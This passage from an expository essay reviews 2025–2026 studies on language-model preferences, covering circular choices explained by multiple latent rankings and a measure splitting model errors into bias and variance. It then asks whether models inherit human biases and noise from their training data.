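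This is less of a problem for the largest models in *Utility Engineering*, which had strong preferences even after pooling. If a model picks the parrot 95 per cent of the time across both orders, it must have picked it at least 90 per cent of the time in each. Wasson and colleagues also made their models answer without reasoning, so the same models might do better in normal use. Earlier researchers found that people's moral judgements do fit a ranking, but they had to pool repeated answers to test this, so the comparison makes people look more consistent than they are.

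Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose an explanation for circular preferences. They had seven open models compare 50 items in pairs, on questions such as which of two cities is larger and whom a runaway car should hit. One model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every test, such circles were too regular to be random deviations from a single ranking, even when the wording and option order stayed the same.

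Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It will then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. They suggest that the rankings come from training on text by millions of people who disagree. If so, a model could become incoherent by imitating people who are each coherent. The number of rankings varied a lot. Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger models, needed only one for three of the four tasks, while OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five to compare cities.

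### Systematic and random errors

*Utility Engineering* suggests that ability makes models more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to find the opposite. They divide a model's errors into bias and variance, as with the café owners' forecasts, but they measure variance by giving one model the same question at least 30 times. An error that recurs every time counts as bias, and errors that differ from run to run count as variance. Their main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of the total due to variance:

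$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it is unrelated to the laws of probability. Because it is a share, it can rise while a model improves. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 10 and 20. The larger model has less of both, but its error-incoherence is 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the small one.

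Hägele and colleagues tested four models or families of models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Hard questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the pattern, because answers to the same question were more erratic, and about equally accurate, when the reasoning was longer than usual. But when the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, the random share fell slightly in all but one model.

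In one family of models, a smaller share of the larger models' errors on easy questions was random. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance but not the bias, which every answer shares.

Both findings can be true. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers to questions of preference, while Hägele and colleagues studied long attempts at problems with a right answer. A model could have consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a long problem. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers before fitting the utilities, which removes some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure.

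It is less clear whether the preferences guide what models do in longer tasks. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* named the option with the highest utility in just over 60 per cent of open-ended questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as an incentive for better work, but this had no reliable effect.

Random errors are noise rather than cognitive biases. Insurance underwriters show this kind of noise when they price the same case differently. People make both kinds of error, so a machine whose remaining errors were mostly random would have lost the human biases but kept the human noise.

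### Machines that learned from people

We can learn little about machines in general from a language model's human errors, because the model may have copied them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi similarly argue in their survey that systems that learn from human data take their biases from the data, while those that follow logical rules go wrong in other ways, because of the rules people gave them.

The absence of an error is more informative. Jhang's models learned from the writing of people who often neglect base rates, but the models hardly neglected them in new problems. This is good evidence that a machine can converse, write programs and reason about a wide range of subjects without this error. But the tests in which evidence steadily increased show that such a machine can still be incoherent, and other human biases may be harder to remove.

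A machine that had learned nothing from people would be a better test of whether limited resources cause human-like errors. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, but it can only play board games. Nobody has yet built a machine with broad abilities this way. If such a machine still gave too much weight to first impressions, limited resources would be a much more likely explanation than they are for a language model.
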